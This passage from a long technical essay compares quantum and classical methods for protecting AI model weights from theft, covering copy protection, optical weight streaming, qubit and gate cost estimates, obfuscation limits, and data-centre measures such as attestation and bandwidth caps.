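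A licence that depends on a quantum key works similarly. In the masked design described earlier, the function F unmasks replies. If F were a leakage-resilient quantum program, an intruder could unmask replies only while connected to the licensee's machine.

A developer could also release weights in parts, each encrypted to the receiving site's public key. An intruder who lost access in March could not decrypt a part sent in April, even if they intercepted it. But they could have decrypted every earlier part while inside, and if they returned in May, they could get the April part too. Releasing the weights in parts no longer helps once the site has loaded them all to run the model.

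Running the whole model as key-fire would avoid this, because the weights would never appear in readable form. As with copy protection, the model would have to be unlearnable and run on a quantum computer, and someone could still distill it.

### Proving where a model can run

Leakage resilience cannot stop someone from physically moving the key. A government that restricts exports of AI models, or a developer that licenses one to a foreign data centre, might want proof that the model is still at the agreed site. In *How To Track Qubits Through Space and Time*, Bartusek, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest that what they call functionality localization could be used to keep a language model inside an authorised data centre.

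They build on position verification, which uses the speed of light to check where someone is. Two verifiers on opposite sides of a site send messages timed to meet there. A prover at the site needs both messages to compute the answer and must return it to both verifiers immediately. If the messages are classical and the prover holds no quantum state, several cheaters placed around the site can copy the messages, forward them to one another, and answer on time. Quantum protocols can prevent this, and several groups have demonstrated simple versions. But those protocols prove only that at least one member of a team is at the site, and the others could hold essential parts of the quantum state elsewhere.

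Functionality localization aims to prove that the site can compute a secret function f and that nowhere else can. The verifiers give the prover a coset state and an obfuscated quantum program that returns f(x) with an authentication tag, a short code that nobody can forge. In simplified form, each test works as follows:

1. The verifiers choose a random input x and one of the two bases, and split this information between their messages so that neither message reveals it alone.
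2. Where the messages meet, the prover learns x and the basis and runs the program to get f(x) and its tag.
3. The prover enters these into a black box, together with the coset state in the chosen basis. If everything is valid, the box releases a random string, which the prover sends back.

The prover uses the coset state in superposition, as in copy protection, so the test leaves the state intact and the verifiers can repeat the test. Bartusek and colleagues prove that if a team passes, someone with access to everything at the site at that moment could compute f on random inputs. Copy protection ensures that nobody elsewhere can do so independently.

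The proof treats obfuscated programs as ideal black boxes. It also requires that f can be copy-protected in principle, although nobody needs to know how, so the doubts about copy-protecting a language model apply here too. Bartusek and colleagues analyse only one dimension of space, though they expect the method to extend to three. They also assume noiseless transmission and exact timing. The required states are highly entangled and hard to prepare. Outside inspectors could not run the test without the verifiers' secrets, because a publicly verifiable version for functions is still an open problem.

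The time a model takes to answer is a further obstacle, because the prover could use any extra delay the verifiers allow to send signals to and from somewhere else. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a ten-millisecond allowance for computation would let the prover be up to 1,500 kilometres away. To place a model within 150 metres, the verifiers could allow only a microsecond.

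The developer would also have to destroy or account for every ordinary copy of the weights, including those on the training cluster, because any of them would let someone run the model elsewhere. The test doesn't stop people at the site from sending the model's replies abroad.

A developer could instead localise a small, fast function, such as F in the masked design. The test would then make the ability to unmask replies depend on the site, but keeping the weights secret would again rely on the obfuscation.

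## Sending weights as light for a client to compute with

A quantum key can restrict who decrypts a model, but the model then has to run on readable weights or inside obfuscated code that nobody can yet build at that size. *Quantum-secure multiparty deep learning* (Sulimany, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2024) applies quantum limits to the weights instead. A server sends a neural network's weights through an optical fibre as very faint laser pulses. The client combines the pulses with its own data, measures only the answer and returns the rest of the light. The server checks the returned light for signs that the client measured more than it should have. Both sides use lasers, amplifiers and detectors like those in telecommunications, and neither needs a quantum computer.

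The protocol is meant to protect the client's data as well as the weights. For example, a hospital could run a company's diagnostic model without showing the company its patients' scans, and the company would not have to hand over the model.

### One inner product, step by step

A neural network mostly computes weighted sums of its inputs, called inner products. If the weights are 3 and 1 and the client's inputs are 0.6 and 0.8, the inner product is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

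1. The server sends one pulse per weight. The amplitude of each light wave is proportional to the weight, so here the amplitudes are 3 and 1.
2. The client mixes the pulses in an interferometer, an arrangement of partly reflecting mirrors set according to its inputs. This produces a result pulse with amplitude 2.6 and a leftover pulse with amplitude −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = −1.8.
3. The client amplifies the result pulse, sends part of it to a detector and keeps the rest, which has the pulse's original strength. If the amplifier triples the power, two thirds of the light goes to the detector.
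4. The client mixes the pulses in reverse, which restores average amplitudes of 3 and 1, and returns them to the server.

The client reads 2.6 from the detector but never measures the leftover pulse, so it cannot work out the two weights. The client then applies the network's nonlinear step electronically and uses the results as inputs to the next layer, whose weights the server then sends.

Amplifying and splitting the result pulse unavoidably adds noise. For an amplifier that multiplies the power by G, the added noise is 2 − 2/G units, where one unit is the natural noise of laser light. With G = 3, that is 4/3 units. The reverse mixing spreads this noise over the returned pulses in proportion to the squares of the inputs, so the pulses in the example receive 0.48 and 0.85 units. A higher gain gives the client a clearer answer, but it disturbs the light more and lets the server learn slightly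 more about the client's data.

### What a few photons reveal

The weights are hard to copy only because the pulses are faint. At an average of four photons per pulse, a typical weight has amplitude 2 and a weight 10% larger has amplitude 2.2. The overlap between these two states is about 0.98, so no measurement can reliably distinguish them and no machine can copy both. At a million photons per pulse, the overlap would be practically zero, and the client could copy the weights like any other classical signal.

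Sulimany and colleagues simulated the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Their network had 784 inputs, 784 hidden neurons and ten outputs, and classified 98% of the images correctly on an ordinary computer. With the optical noise added, it classified more than 96% correctly at about four photons per weight and a gain of 3.

They then bounded what a dishonest client could learn, using Holevo's theorem, which limits how much classical information anyone can extract from a quantum state. If no light is lost, the client learns less than 0.1 bits per weight. Neural networks usually need about 8 bits per weight, although the most aggressive compression methods use only one. The server learns less than 0.01 bits about each of the client's inputs. *Quantum-Secure Private Inference from Vacuum Fluctuations* (Sulimany, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) summarises the version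 published in *Physical Review X*, which reports over 95% accuracy and less than 0.1 bits of leakage per weight and per input.

The 2024 bound on weight leakage assumes that a dishonest client attacks every pulse separately and in the same way. The 2025 version covers more kinds of attack, but still only those that treat the pulses independently and identically. This is a significant restriction because an honest client's equipment already makes hundreds of pulses interfere with one another, and a dishonest client could use it to attack many pulses jointly.

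The 2024 analysis also assumes that the server can average over a very large number of pulses. In the first layer of the simulated network, honest use adds only about 0.0017 units of noise per pulse. Even with perfect detectors and all 614,656 pulses in that layer, the server's estimate of this noise would have a standard error of about 0.0013. The server would need to combine many passes to reliably tell an honest client from one that caused twice as much noise.

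The check also comes after the client has had the light. Sulimany and Trajtenberg-Mills (2026), in *Quantum-Secured AI*, describe it as mainly an after-the-fact alert. A client could keep all the pulses and return nothing. Over 15 kilometres of fibre, the server would notice after about 150 microseconds. At 10 billion pulses per second, it would have sent 1.5 million by then. If the server stopped immediately, the client would have more than the whole MNIST network but only a tiny fraction of a large language model.

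### Light lost in the fibre

Fibres absorb some of the light, and the server cannot distinguish this loss from light the client kept. A cautious estimate of the leakage therefore has to count all the missing light as kept by the client. Sulimany and colleagues calculate that with losses of up to 6 decibels, which they consider standard for local and metropolitan networks, the leakage can reach 4 bits per weight. At 6 decibels only a quarter of the light completes the round trip, so the client could have kept an average of three of the four photons in each pulse.

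Some language models run on weights of 4 bits or fewer, so at this level of loss the bound no longer rules out a client getting a usable copy of the model in a single pass. Shorter fibres lose less light, but the same formula still allows a leak of 1.8 bits per weight at a loss of 1 decibel, or about a fifth of the light. Losses inside the client's equipment also count, because the server cannot inspect it.

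### Repeated queries

These figures are for one pass through the network. A language model uses its weights again for every token it generates, so the leakage can add up over a single reply. At 0.1 bits per weight per pass, the bound reaches 8 bits per weight after 80 tokens.

A client can also learn the weights while following the protocol exactly, because it chooses the inputs to each layer. The server then detects only the noise it expects from honest use. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so without noise, 784 well-chosen inputs would be enough to recover the weights of a 784-input layer. Noise in the answers makes this slow, and a rough calculation suggests that at four photons per weight and a gain of 3, the client would need about 90,000 passes to learn each weight to 4 bits.

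Sulimany and colleagues propose sending a different but equivalent set of weights each time. The server can shuffle the neurons in a hidden layer along with their connections. If the network uses ReLU, a common nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero, the server can also double the weights leading into a neuron and halve those leading out of it. The network's outputs stay the same, but the client can't simply average its measurements of a given pulse over many passes. Many current language models use smoother nonlinear steps, which would leave the server with fewer ways to rescale the weights.

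Shuffling hides less than the enormous number of possible orderings suggests. Choosing one ordering of 784 neurons at random takes about 6,400 random bits, while a leak of 0.1 bits from each weight in the first layer comes to about 61,000 bits. Most of the leaked information could therefore still be about the model itself, and a client who managed to match up the neurons from different passes could combine it. The 2024 paper gives no bound on how much leakage accumulates when the server shuffles the neurons.

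### Whether larger models leak less

Sulimany and colleagues expect large models to leak less per weight than their small test network. Each inner product adds the same total noise however many weights it involves, so each returned pulse receives a smaller share in a wider layer. Without loss, their formula gives about 0.06 bits per weight for 784 inputs and about 0.006 for 12,288, a width found in large language models. The total leakage from one inner product rises from about 49 bits to 70, but is spread over 16 times as many weights.

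This advantage depends on the client mixing the whole layer at once. Optical loss currently limits the proposed equipment to a few dozen pulses. A client could divide a layer into blocks of 32 inputs and add up the results electronically, but the noise from each block would then fall on only 32 pulses, and the formula would give about 0.7 bits per weight however wide the layer is.

It also assumes that four photons per weight are enough for a large model. At that level, the noise in a typical inner product is about two thirds as large as the result. A digit classifier with one hidden layer can tolerate this, but a language model passes its results through dozens of layers, where errors can build up. Using 400 photons per weight would increase the leakage in the 12,288-input layer to about 0.3 bits per weight, again assuming no loss.

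In *LIELLA*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated how optical noise affects TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, when it is streamed to clients. Each client adds a small set of private weights to adapt the model to its own task, which here was classifying sentences as positive or negative. When the private weights were trained without noise, accuracy was 50.9% at roughly 620 photons per multiplication, about the same as guessing, and 83.3% at 5,000. Training with noise raised accuracy at 5,000 photons to 91.6%. Their receivers work differently and measure all the incoming light, so these photon counts don't carry over directly. But the results suggest that a language model might need considerably more light than an MNIST classifier, or special training to cope with the noise.

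### Seconds per token

In MIT News' *New security protocol shields data from attackers during cloud-based computation* (2024), Sulimany presents the protocol as a way to use models like GPT-4 privately. Speed is a serious problem at that scale because, for each token, the server has to send every weight the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take 10 seconds per token on a channel carrying 10 billion pulses per second, and a 500-token reply would take about 83 minutes. The server can encode two weights in each pulse by using two independent components of the light wave, which would halve these times.

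Parallel channels would help more, because one fibre can carry many wavelengths at once. Using 100 channels would cut the time per token to a tenth of a second. Each channel would need its own modulation and detection, and the client would need enough interferometers to process all the incoming pulses. The leakage per token would stay the same, because the client would receive the same pulses in less time.

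Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which would also reduce the traffic. But the client would have to tell the server which part of the model it needed next, and that would reveal something about its data.

Systems that stream weights by ordinary bright light save time by processing many tokens together. In the data-centre design proposed in *Broadcast, Don't Replicate* (2026), each weight that arrives multiplies the data for a whole batch of tokens before it is gone. Batching is a problem for the faint-light protocol, because every additional inner product takes more information from the same pulses. Sulimany and colleagues find that sharing the light equally between two clients doubles the noise the server sees and halves each client's signal-to-noise ratio. A client with 784 different inputs could measure all the light in a 784-input layer.

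A client that avoided batching would need a separate pass for each token in the prompt and the reply. Processing a 1,000-token prompt would then take almost three hours on one channel, or 100 seconds on 100 channels.

### From simulation to a working link

The protocol's reported accuracy comes from simulation. In February 2026, Sulimany and Trajtenberg-Mills still listed a laboratory prototype as a next step. CORDIS, the EU's research database, describes a project to demonstrate the method on an optical network at MIT and then test it with healthcare devices. Eleni Diamanti, a quantum communication researcher who was not involved in the work, told MIT News that the implementation appeared realistic but she was waiting to see how it performed with experimental imperfections.

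Experimenters have already streamed weights by light, but without the security check. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier system, Netcast, which ran a neural network on weights sent through 86 kilometres of installed fibre. Netcast reveals the weights to the client, and the TinyLlama simulation also assumes that the shared weights are public. Keeping the weights secret would require the faint pulses, the return path and the noise check, over a link with very little loss.

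If all of that worked, the protocol would mainly restrict a dishonest licensee. A client unwilling to send its data elsewhere could use the model on its own premises without receiving the weight file. Someone tapping the fibre would get only faint pulses and would disturb the returned light. The client could still distill the model from its answers and, unlike an ordinary remote user, would see the outputs of every layer.

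The server needs an ordinary, readable copy of the weights to set the strength of each pulse. An outsider who breaks into the server, or an insider with access to its storage, can copy the weights without intercepting the light. An ordinary hosted service has the same weakness but never sends its weights to customers. A developer concerned only about its weights would therefore do better to keep the model on its own server and send back answers. The optical protocol is useful when the customer's data must also stay private.

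## Counting the qubits, gates and storage time each scheme needs

Apart from the optical protocol, most of the schemes need quantum memory. Copy-protecting a whole model also requires a quantum computer that can run that model.

Physical qubits are fragile, so error correction spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones and keeps checking them for errors. Engineers usually measure how much work ordinary arithmetic takes on an error-corrected machine by counting Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and protecting it from errors takes far more effort than protecting simpler gates such as the Hadamard gate.

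The table lists estimates of what each scheme needs for roughly 128-bit security, meaning that the best attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Complete published counts are rare, so many entries are rough calculations from the constructions.

| Scheme | Logical qubits | Error correction | Storage time | Quantum work per use | Classical overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclonable encryption of a 256-bit key (Pauli) | 33,000 | Yes, or nearly perfect optics | Until decryption, perhaps years | Single-qubit measurements | 8-kilobyte secret key |
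| Unclonable encryption of a 256-bit key (Clifford) | 383 | Yes | Until decryption, perhaps years | About 100,000 gates, no Toffolis | 37-kilobyte secret key |
| One-time token | 65,000 | Yes | Until the query | Single-qubit measurements | Obfuscated model on ordinary computers |
| Nightly theft test for a 256-bit key | 768, plus workspace | Yes | Years | Preparing a second coset state under encryption | Homomorphic encryption |
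| Copy-protected decryption key | 16,000 or more, plus workspace | Yes | Life of the key | Running obfuscated code in superposition | Obfuscated decryption program |
| Copy-protected model | 16,000 or more, plus at least 100,000 of workspace | Yes | Life of the licence | 10¹³ Toffolis per token, before obfuscation | Obfuscated program containing the weights |
| Weights sent as light | None | No | Microseconds in the fibre | 10¹¹ faint pulses per token | Readable weights on the server |

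The Pauli scheme looks the easiest to build because it needs no entanglement, but it tolerates very little noise. With 128 qubits per message bit, the recipient multiplies about 96 measurement results to get each bit, and one wrong result flips it. If 1% of the results are wrong, the recipient reads each bit correctly only 57% of the time. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the recipient reads about 99% of the bits correctly, and an ordinary error-correcting code could repair the rest, though it would need more qubits.

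### How large a quantum key has to be

A customer usually receives a quantum key or token long before using it. Shmueli and Zhandry (2025), in *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory*, therefore treat long-term memory as a separate resource from the memory needed during computation. They expect long-term memory to be more expensive and harder to maintain.

Many schemes give each bit of the input its own quantum state, although a four-bit example needs only one state. Each state needs at least λ qubits, where λ is the security parameter. Users can shorten a long input to a fingerprint of λ bits, so the key needs λ states and about λ² qubits in total, or 16,384 for λ = 128.

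With a 128-bit fingerprint, an attacker could find two prompts that share a fingerprint in about 2⁶⁴ steps and use one token for both. A 256-bit fingerprint prevents this but makes the token larger. If each bit gets a 256-qubit state, one token takes 65,536 qubits, and a customer who wanted to keep 1,000 queries in reserve would have to store about 65.5 million. The first provably secure one-shot signatures needed about λ³ qubits each, or two million for λ = 128.

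Shmueli and Zhandry reduced the size of signing keys to a fixed multiple of λ. In their scheme, a single coset state signs the whole message, and the signature is any string in the coset that begins with the message. Such a string is difficult to get, because measuring all the qubits would match a 128-bit message with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

A user who measures the wrong bit can correct it. Suppose the user wants to sign a 1 with the four-string subspace used earlier, {0000, 1100, 0110, 1010}, but measures the first qubit and gets 0. The qubits are now in the state (|0000⟩ + |0110⟩)/√2. The user applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit, flips the sign of every string outside A⊥, and applies the Hadamard gates again. This gives (|1100⟩ + |1010⟩)/√2, in which both strings begin with 1. Shmueli and Zhandry extend this correction to long messages, fixing bits one at a time or many in parallel.

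Reducing the number of qubits also required changing the security proof. The older proof built a large function out of λ small ones running side by side, which alone forced each state to have about λ² qubits. A function with more algebraic structure can replace it and needs only about λ qubits. No scheme can use fewer than some constant multiple of λ qubits, because an attacker could find a shorter key by brute force.

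The linear size is proved for a classical oracle. When actual code replaces the oracle, the key takes about λ or λ² qubits, depending on the assumptions. Shmueli and Zhandry suggest that their methods could also shrink copy-protected programs and one-time programs, but leave this to future work. A merged paper, *Uncloneable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Huang, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026), adds a version that always signs correctly.

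The smaller key requires more computing. Users of the older tokens only measure them, whereas signing with the smaller key may require a correction step that runs a checker in superposition. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* gives gate counts for a scheme that signs one bit this way. At λ = 10, where an attacker's chance of success is roughly one in a thousand, the key has 210 qubits but the computation needs 2,438. Creating a key takes 678 million gates, including 56 million Toffolis. Signing takes up to 761 million gates, including 64 million Toffolis, but half the time the first measurement gives the right result and the user can skip the correction.

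At λ = 128, the same formulas give about 33,000 qubits for the key, at least 550,000 logical qubits for the computer, and about six trillion Toffoli gates for one part of key creation alone. The linear-size schemes should avoid most of this growth, but nobody has published gate counts for them.

The published counts also leave out obfuscation. The circuit omits a scrambling step from the original scheme to save gates, and the paper describes two attacks that use this omission to make a second copy of a key. Fixing this would need an obfuscator for quantum circuits, and the paper leaves the fix to future work.

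### Keeping the qubits alive

An unclonable key would have to last for months or years. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, used 101 physical qubits to hold one logical qubit for about 0.3 milliseconds on average. In November 2025 Quantinuum reported 48 logical qubits on a machine with 98 physical qubits, but its error-correcting code protects them much less than long storage would require. Physicists at Tsinghua University estimated in 2021 that a single trapped ion could keep its state for over an hour. Newer machines may well have passed these figures.

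The nightly theft test is especially demanding. To stay within its limit on false alarms, it can tolerate a bit flip in each of its 768 qubits only about once in 77,000 years. On Google's Willow chip, each step up in the size of the error-correcting code roughly halved the error rate. If that trend continued, each logical qubit would need about 20,000 physical qubits, or 16 million in total. If better physical qubits let each step cut errors tenfold, fewer than two million would be enough.

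This calculation assumes that errors occur independently, but Google found bursts of correlated errors about once an hour, which limited even its largest codes. Stambler warns that simple noise models fail in practice, especially over long periods, so the resources needed for long-term storage are uncertain.

Stambler's design works with short-lived tokens by exchanging them for fresh ones before they decay. It handles noise by using many tokens for each input bit and accepting the majority result. For 1,000 runs on 256-bit inputs with an overall failure risk of 1%, a rough calculation gives about 50 tokens per bit if each token works 90% of the time, and about 850 if each works 60% of the time. The exchanges can never stop for longer than a token lasts, and the design relies on a trusted hardware box.

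Most schemes also need a quantum link to deliver the states. *Digital signatures with classical shadows on near-term quantum computers* (2026) describes low-noise quantum communication and long-lived quantum memory as still challenging in practice. In early 2025, physicists at Oxford ran a quantum gate with 86% fidelity over a link between two ion-trap modules about two metres apart. If a link damaged 14% of the qubits it carried, a 256-qubit state would arrive with about 36 errors. Engineers can combine many poor entangled pairs into fewer good ones, but this slows the link.

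### Backing up something nobody can copy

The holder of a quantum key cannot simply keep a spare copy in case the hardware fails. An issuer who kept the instructions for making the key could replace it, but thieves could steal those instructions.

Yamaguchi and Kempf found a partial way around this in *Encrypted Qubits can be Cloned* (2025), which was published in *Physical Review Letters* in January 2026. Physics World's *Encrypted qubits can be cloned and stored in multiple locations* (2026) explains the method. The owner prepares several entangled pairs, each with a signal qubit and a noise qubit. The qubit to be stored interacts with each signal qubit in turn, leaving an encrypted clone in each one. The noise qubits record the exact noise that hides the clones but contain no information about the original qubit.

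Anyone with one signal qubit and all the noise qubits can recover the original. Decryption changes the noise qubits, so they cannot decrypt a second clone, and the no-cloning theorem still holds. The method does not help a thief supply two accomplices, because each could have an encrypted clone but only one could decrypt it.

With encrypted cloning, the owner could back up the data by putting encrypted clones on five servers, and could still recover it after losing four. However, the noise qubits are a quantum key that nobody can copy, and losing them would make every clone useless.

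A thief who takes only part of the system may also learn something. *Full characterization of informative subsets in Quantum Encrypted Cloning* (2026) studies which combinations of qubits carry information about the original, and cites an earlier paper, *Encrypted clones can leak*.

Kempf told Physics World that the team had run hundreds of rounds of cloning on an IBM Heron 2 processor. *Experimental demonstration that qubits can be cloned at will* (2026) later reported the results. Physicists Barry Sanders and Seth Lloyd, who commented on the work, agreed that quantum cloud storage is still hypothetical.

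An owner who mainly fears losing a site could instead use a quantum error-correcting code. The five-qubit code spreads one logical qubit over five sites, and any three can restore its state if the other two are lost. Two parts alone reveal nothing about the state, but a thief who took three would have the key. No code could let two separate groups of sites each restore the same key, because that would clone it. Key-fire would allow real copies, but it would give up protection against insiders who can carry quantum states away.

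### Running a whole model in superposition

Copy-protecting a model requires far more quantum resources than storing its key. A language model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs about 100 billion multiply-adds per token. At 8-bit precision, each multiply-add takes roughly 100 Toffoli gates, so one token takes about 10¹³ Toffoli gates.

Estimates for breaking encryption suggest how quickly a future machine might run these gates. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under a week, using about 6.5 billion Toffolis. That is roughly 11,000 Toffolis per second. At that rate, one token would take about 30 years. In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could factor a number of the same size in eight hours. That implies about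 90,000 Toffolis per second, or three and a half years per token.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All of the figures leave out obfuscation.

| Task | Toffoli gates | At 11,000 per second | At 1 million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 100 billion weights, 8-bit | 10¹³ | 30 years | 4 months |
| The same with 4-bit weights | 4 × 10¹² | 12 years | 6 weeks |
| One token, 1 billion weights, 8-bit | 10¹¹ | 15 weeks | 28 hours |
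| One token, with both steps of copy protection and their reversal | 4 × 10¹³ | 120 years | 15 months |
| Processing a 1,000-token prompt | 10¹⁶ | 30,000 years | 320 years |

The number of active weights matters much more than their precision. The fourfold increase for copy protection comes from doing two runs, one for the masked answer and one for the mask, and then reversing each. Only the masked answer depends on the model, but an obfuscated circuit would probably have to do the same work in both runs to hide which one it was computing.

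Prompts take a lot of computation because the model has to process every token in them. Ordinary servers save the intermediate results and reuse them when generating the reply. A copy-protected program could do the same by returning those results in encrypted form, but it would still have to process the prompt once.

Parallel hardware would make the largest difference, because a neural network can do most of the multiplications within a layer at the same time. If a 100-layer model needs 1,000 successive steps per layer, and each step takes ten microseconds (the control delay in Gidney's estimate), a large enough machine could produce a token in about a second. It would have to run 10¹³ Toffolis per second, about a billion times as many as Gidney's machine. No known law of physics rules this out, but at the efficiency of Gidney's machine it would take nearly 10¹⁵ physical qubits.

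The whole computation has to be quantum because the obfuscation must blend the key check with the model so that nobody can separate them. The customer's prompt is ordinary text, and the model's answer is the same for every string in the coset state. A customer who could see which part of the program was the model could therefore run that part on an ordinary computer and use qubits only to check the key. But that customer would also have the weights, and could run the model without the key.

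One-time tokens and the masked design avoid this cost, but both still need an obfuscated model.

### What obfuscation costs

The Ethereum Foundation's Machina iO project is trying to build practical indistinguishability obfuscation. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If the four bits are the circuit's input, a 16-entry lookup table would do the same job.

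Even this figure leaves out part of the work. In his July 2025 slides, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) explained that the implementation supported only linear operations on encrypted data and hid a fixed key instead of the whole circuit. It also lacked the final step that turns the project's weaker form of obfuscation into the full version. He warned that the chosen parameters might provide less security than assumed.

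PSE's project roadmap, *Machina iO*, set a target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. It describes this as the first practical obfuscation beyond the scale of a lookup table. The same page listed the roadmap as 10% complete.

Older obfuscators handled larger programs. One team obfuscated a pseudorandom function with 62,000 gates and a 12-bit input in under four hours, and each evaluation took about an hour. But these systems are secure only if the factors of a large number stay secret, and a quantum computer could find those factors.

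In the newest theoretical work, *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) use matrix multiplications in place of a slow encryption procedure that earlier schemes repeat for every input bit. They estimate that this makes that part of the evaluation at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. It now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the time needed to evaluate the obfuscated program, and a decryption step takes up most of the rest. If the improved part took one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, over two million times the age of the universe. The researchers write that indistinguishability obfuscation "remains far from practical".

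The size of the obfuscated program has improved more. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* reviews this history. In an early family of constructions, even after improvements, the obfuscated size grew as the fifth power of the original program's size. The obfuscated version of a program with 10¹³ gates would have had a size of about 10⁶⁵, ignoring constant factors. With some newer methods, the obfuscated size grows almost in proportion to the original, if there is a short proof that the two versions compared in the security argument compute the same function.

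In another recent method, the size of the obfuscated program depends only on its secret part. This is promising for signature checkers and masking functions, whose secrets are short keys. It helps much less with an AI model because the secret part is the weights.

Obfuscation would also slow the program down, which would be a much bigger problem for copy protection than for one-time tokens. If obfuscation made a model a million times slower, a copy-protected version would take 30 million years per output token at 11,000 Toffolis per second. With a one-time token, the obfuscated model runs on ordinary processors. A modern GPU can do the arithmetic for one output token of a 100-billion-weight model in about 0.2 milliseconds, so with the same slowdown it would take 200 seconds, or about 0.2 seconds if 1,000 GPUs could share the work perfectly. At that overhead, one-time tokens would be usable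 long before copy-protected models, provided the obfuscated program still fitted in memory.

### Limits that better hardware would not remove

Obfuscation is mainly a mathematical problem, unlike the engineering problems of building longer-lived memory, less noisy links and faster gates. A better quantum computer would not make an obfuscated program smaller or prove that the program hides a neural network's weights.

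Better quantum hardware would weaken some protections, because a machine that could run a copy-protected model efficiently could also carry out the rewinding attack on one-time tokens for deterministic models.

A copy-protected model that took 30 years to produce a token would also be too slow to distill, but nobody would license it. At one token per second, a single machine would need about 500 years to produce 16 billion tokens, the estimated size of the distillation campaign against Claude. A licensee with 500 such machines could do it in a year without copying any of the quantum keys.

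## Comparing quantum schemes with the classical security that guards weights today

Developers who need to protect weights this year have to rely on classical security. Researchers have repeatedly broken parts of it since 2025, but it runs on existing hardware and, unlike most quantum schemes, covers the stages at which weights are readable. A quantum scheme is worth adopting only if it stops something that classical security does not.

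RAND's 2024 analysis ranks defences in five security levels by the attackers they can withstand. In *Security*, a 2025 talk, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force explained that SL1 stops amateurs, SL3 deals with cybercrime groups and insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that is a state's priority target. The task force, a non-profit group, has since drafted requirements for SL5. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on the theft with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, which the draft says does not imply endorsement.

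Companies' own commitments have been more modest. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It designed these measures mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

### How the classical measures work

The owner encrypts the weight file under a key k and stores k only in encrypted form, protected by a hardware security module, a hardened device that holds a master key and never releases it. A machine that needs the weights sends the encrypted k to the module, which checks the machine's permission, records the request and returns k. A stolen disk is useless by itself, but every machine that runs the model still receives k and the readable weights.

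Confidential computing limits who can read them there. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. When a protected program starts, the chip computes and signs a fingerprint of the software. With this process, called remote attestation, a distant key server can check the signature and send k only to a genuine chip running approved software.

In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard for this process, the Weight Custody Manifest, aimed at developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange:

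1. The protected program asks a key server for a random challenge that works only once.
2. The processor, and the GPU if the developer requires it, signs a statement that ties together the challenge, the program's fingerprint and a key for receiving the secret.
3. The server checks the signatures and the chip maker's certificates, including whether any have been revoked.
4. If everything meets the developer's conditions, the server encrypts the weights key so that only that program can read it.

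OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers, but the public demo runs in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 published tests skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. A developer can use the demo and tests to check the protocol's logic but not the hardware. The standard also lets a developer withdraw access later, though this cannot take back weights that a customer has already extracted.

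Under joint access, no single employee can obtain the weights. Besides splitting k into two strings, an owner can share it so that any two of several custodians can recover it. Suppose k is 7. The owner picks a random line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x, and gives three custodians its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two custodians can use their values to work out the line, and therefore k. Real systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, so that one value alone is equally consistent with every possible k. Thiergart and colleagues call for two people to authorise critical operations on the weights, and for two to be present at all times in the machine rooms.

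They also want those machines on a network with no outside connection. The weights sit within it in a "Weight Enclave", where only tested and signed code may run and special hardware limits how much data can leave. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) list model theft among the major threats and likewise suggest rate-limited gateways for high-security sites.

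Tamper-evident enclosures show that someone has opened a device. Better ones also respond, for example by erasing the keys inside. Thiergart and colleagues want this protection to extend to a chip's computing cores, because the data there must be readable during computation. They note that the makers of commercial AI chips currently exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. Some specialised chips are designed to resist such attacks. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD announced a tamper-resistant line in November 2026, but it belongs to a family of edge devices, not data-centre GPUs.

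A physically unclonable function (PUF) uses tiny manufacturing differences between chips. When a chip powers up, for instance, some memory cells tend to start at 0 and others at 1, and the chip can turn this pattern into a key. A thief who takes the chip while it is switched off finds no stored key. "Unclonable" here means only that copying is difficult, whereas the quantum no-cloning theorem rules out perfectly copying an unknown state. In 2010 Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues trained software to imitate several PUF designs, and in 2013 Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues physically reproduced one chip's pattern on another. The derived key is also made of ordinary bits, so anyone who reads it can copy it.

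### How long a terabyte takes under a cap

If a site limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, sending out a one-terabyte model takes at least 1,000 days. At 10 gigabytes a day it takes at least 100 days, and at 100 megabytes a day about 27 years. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression shortens these times, in some cases from months to days. The owner therefore has to set the limit well below what the model's uncompressed size would suggest.

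Slow theft also gives defenders more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues' model assumes that the defender has a fixed chance p of catching the thief each day, so the thief goes uncaught for T days with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1%, the thief has a 37% chance of lasting 100 days, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000.

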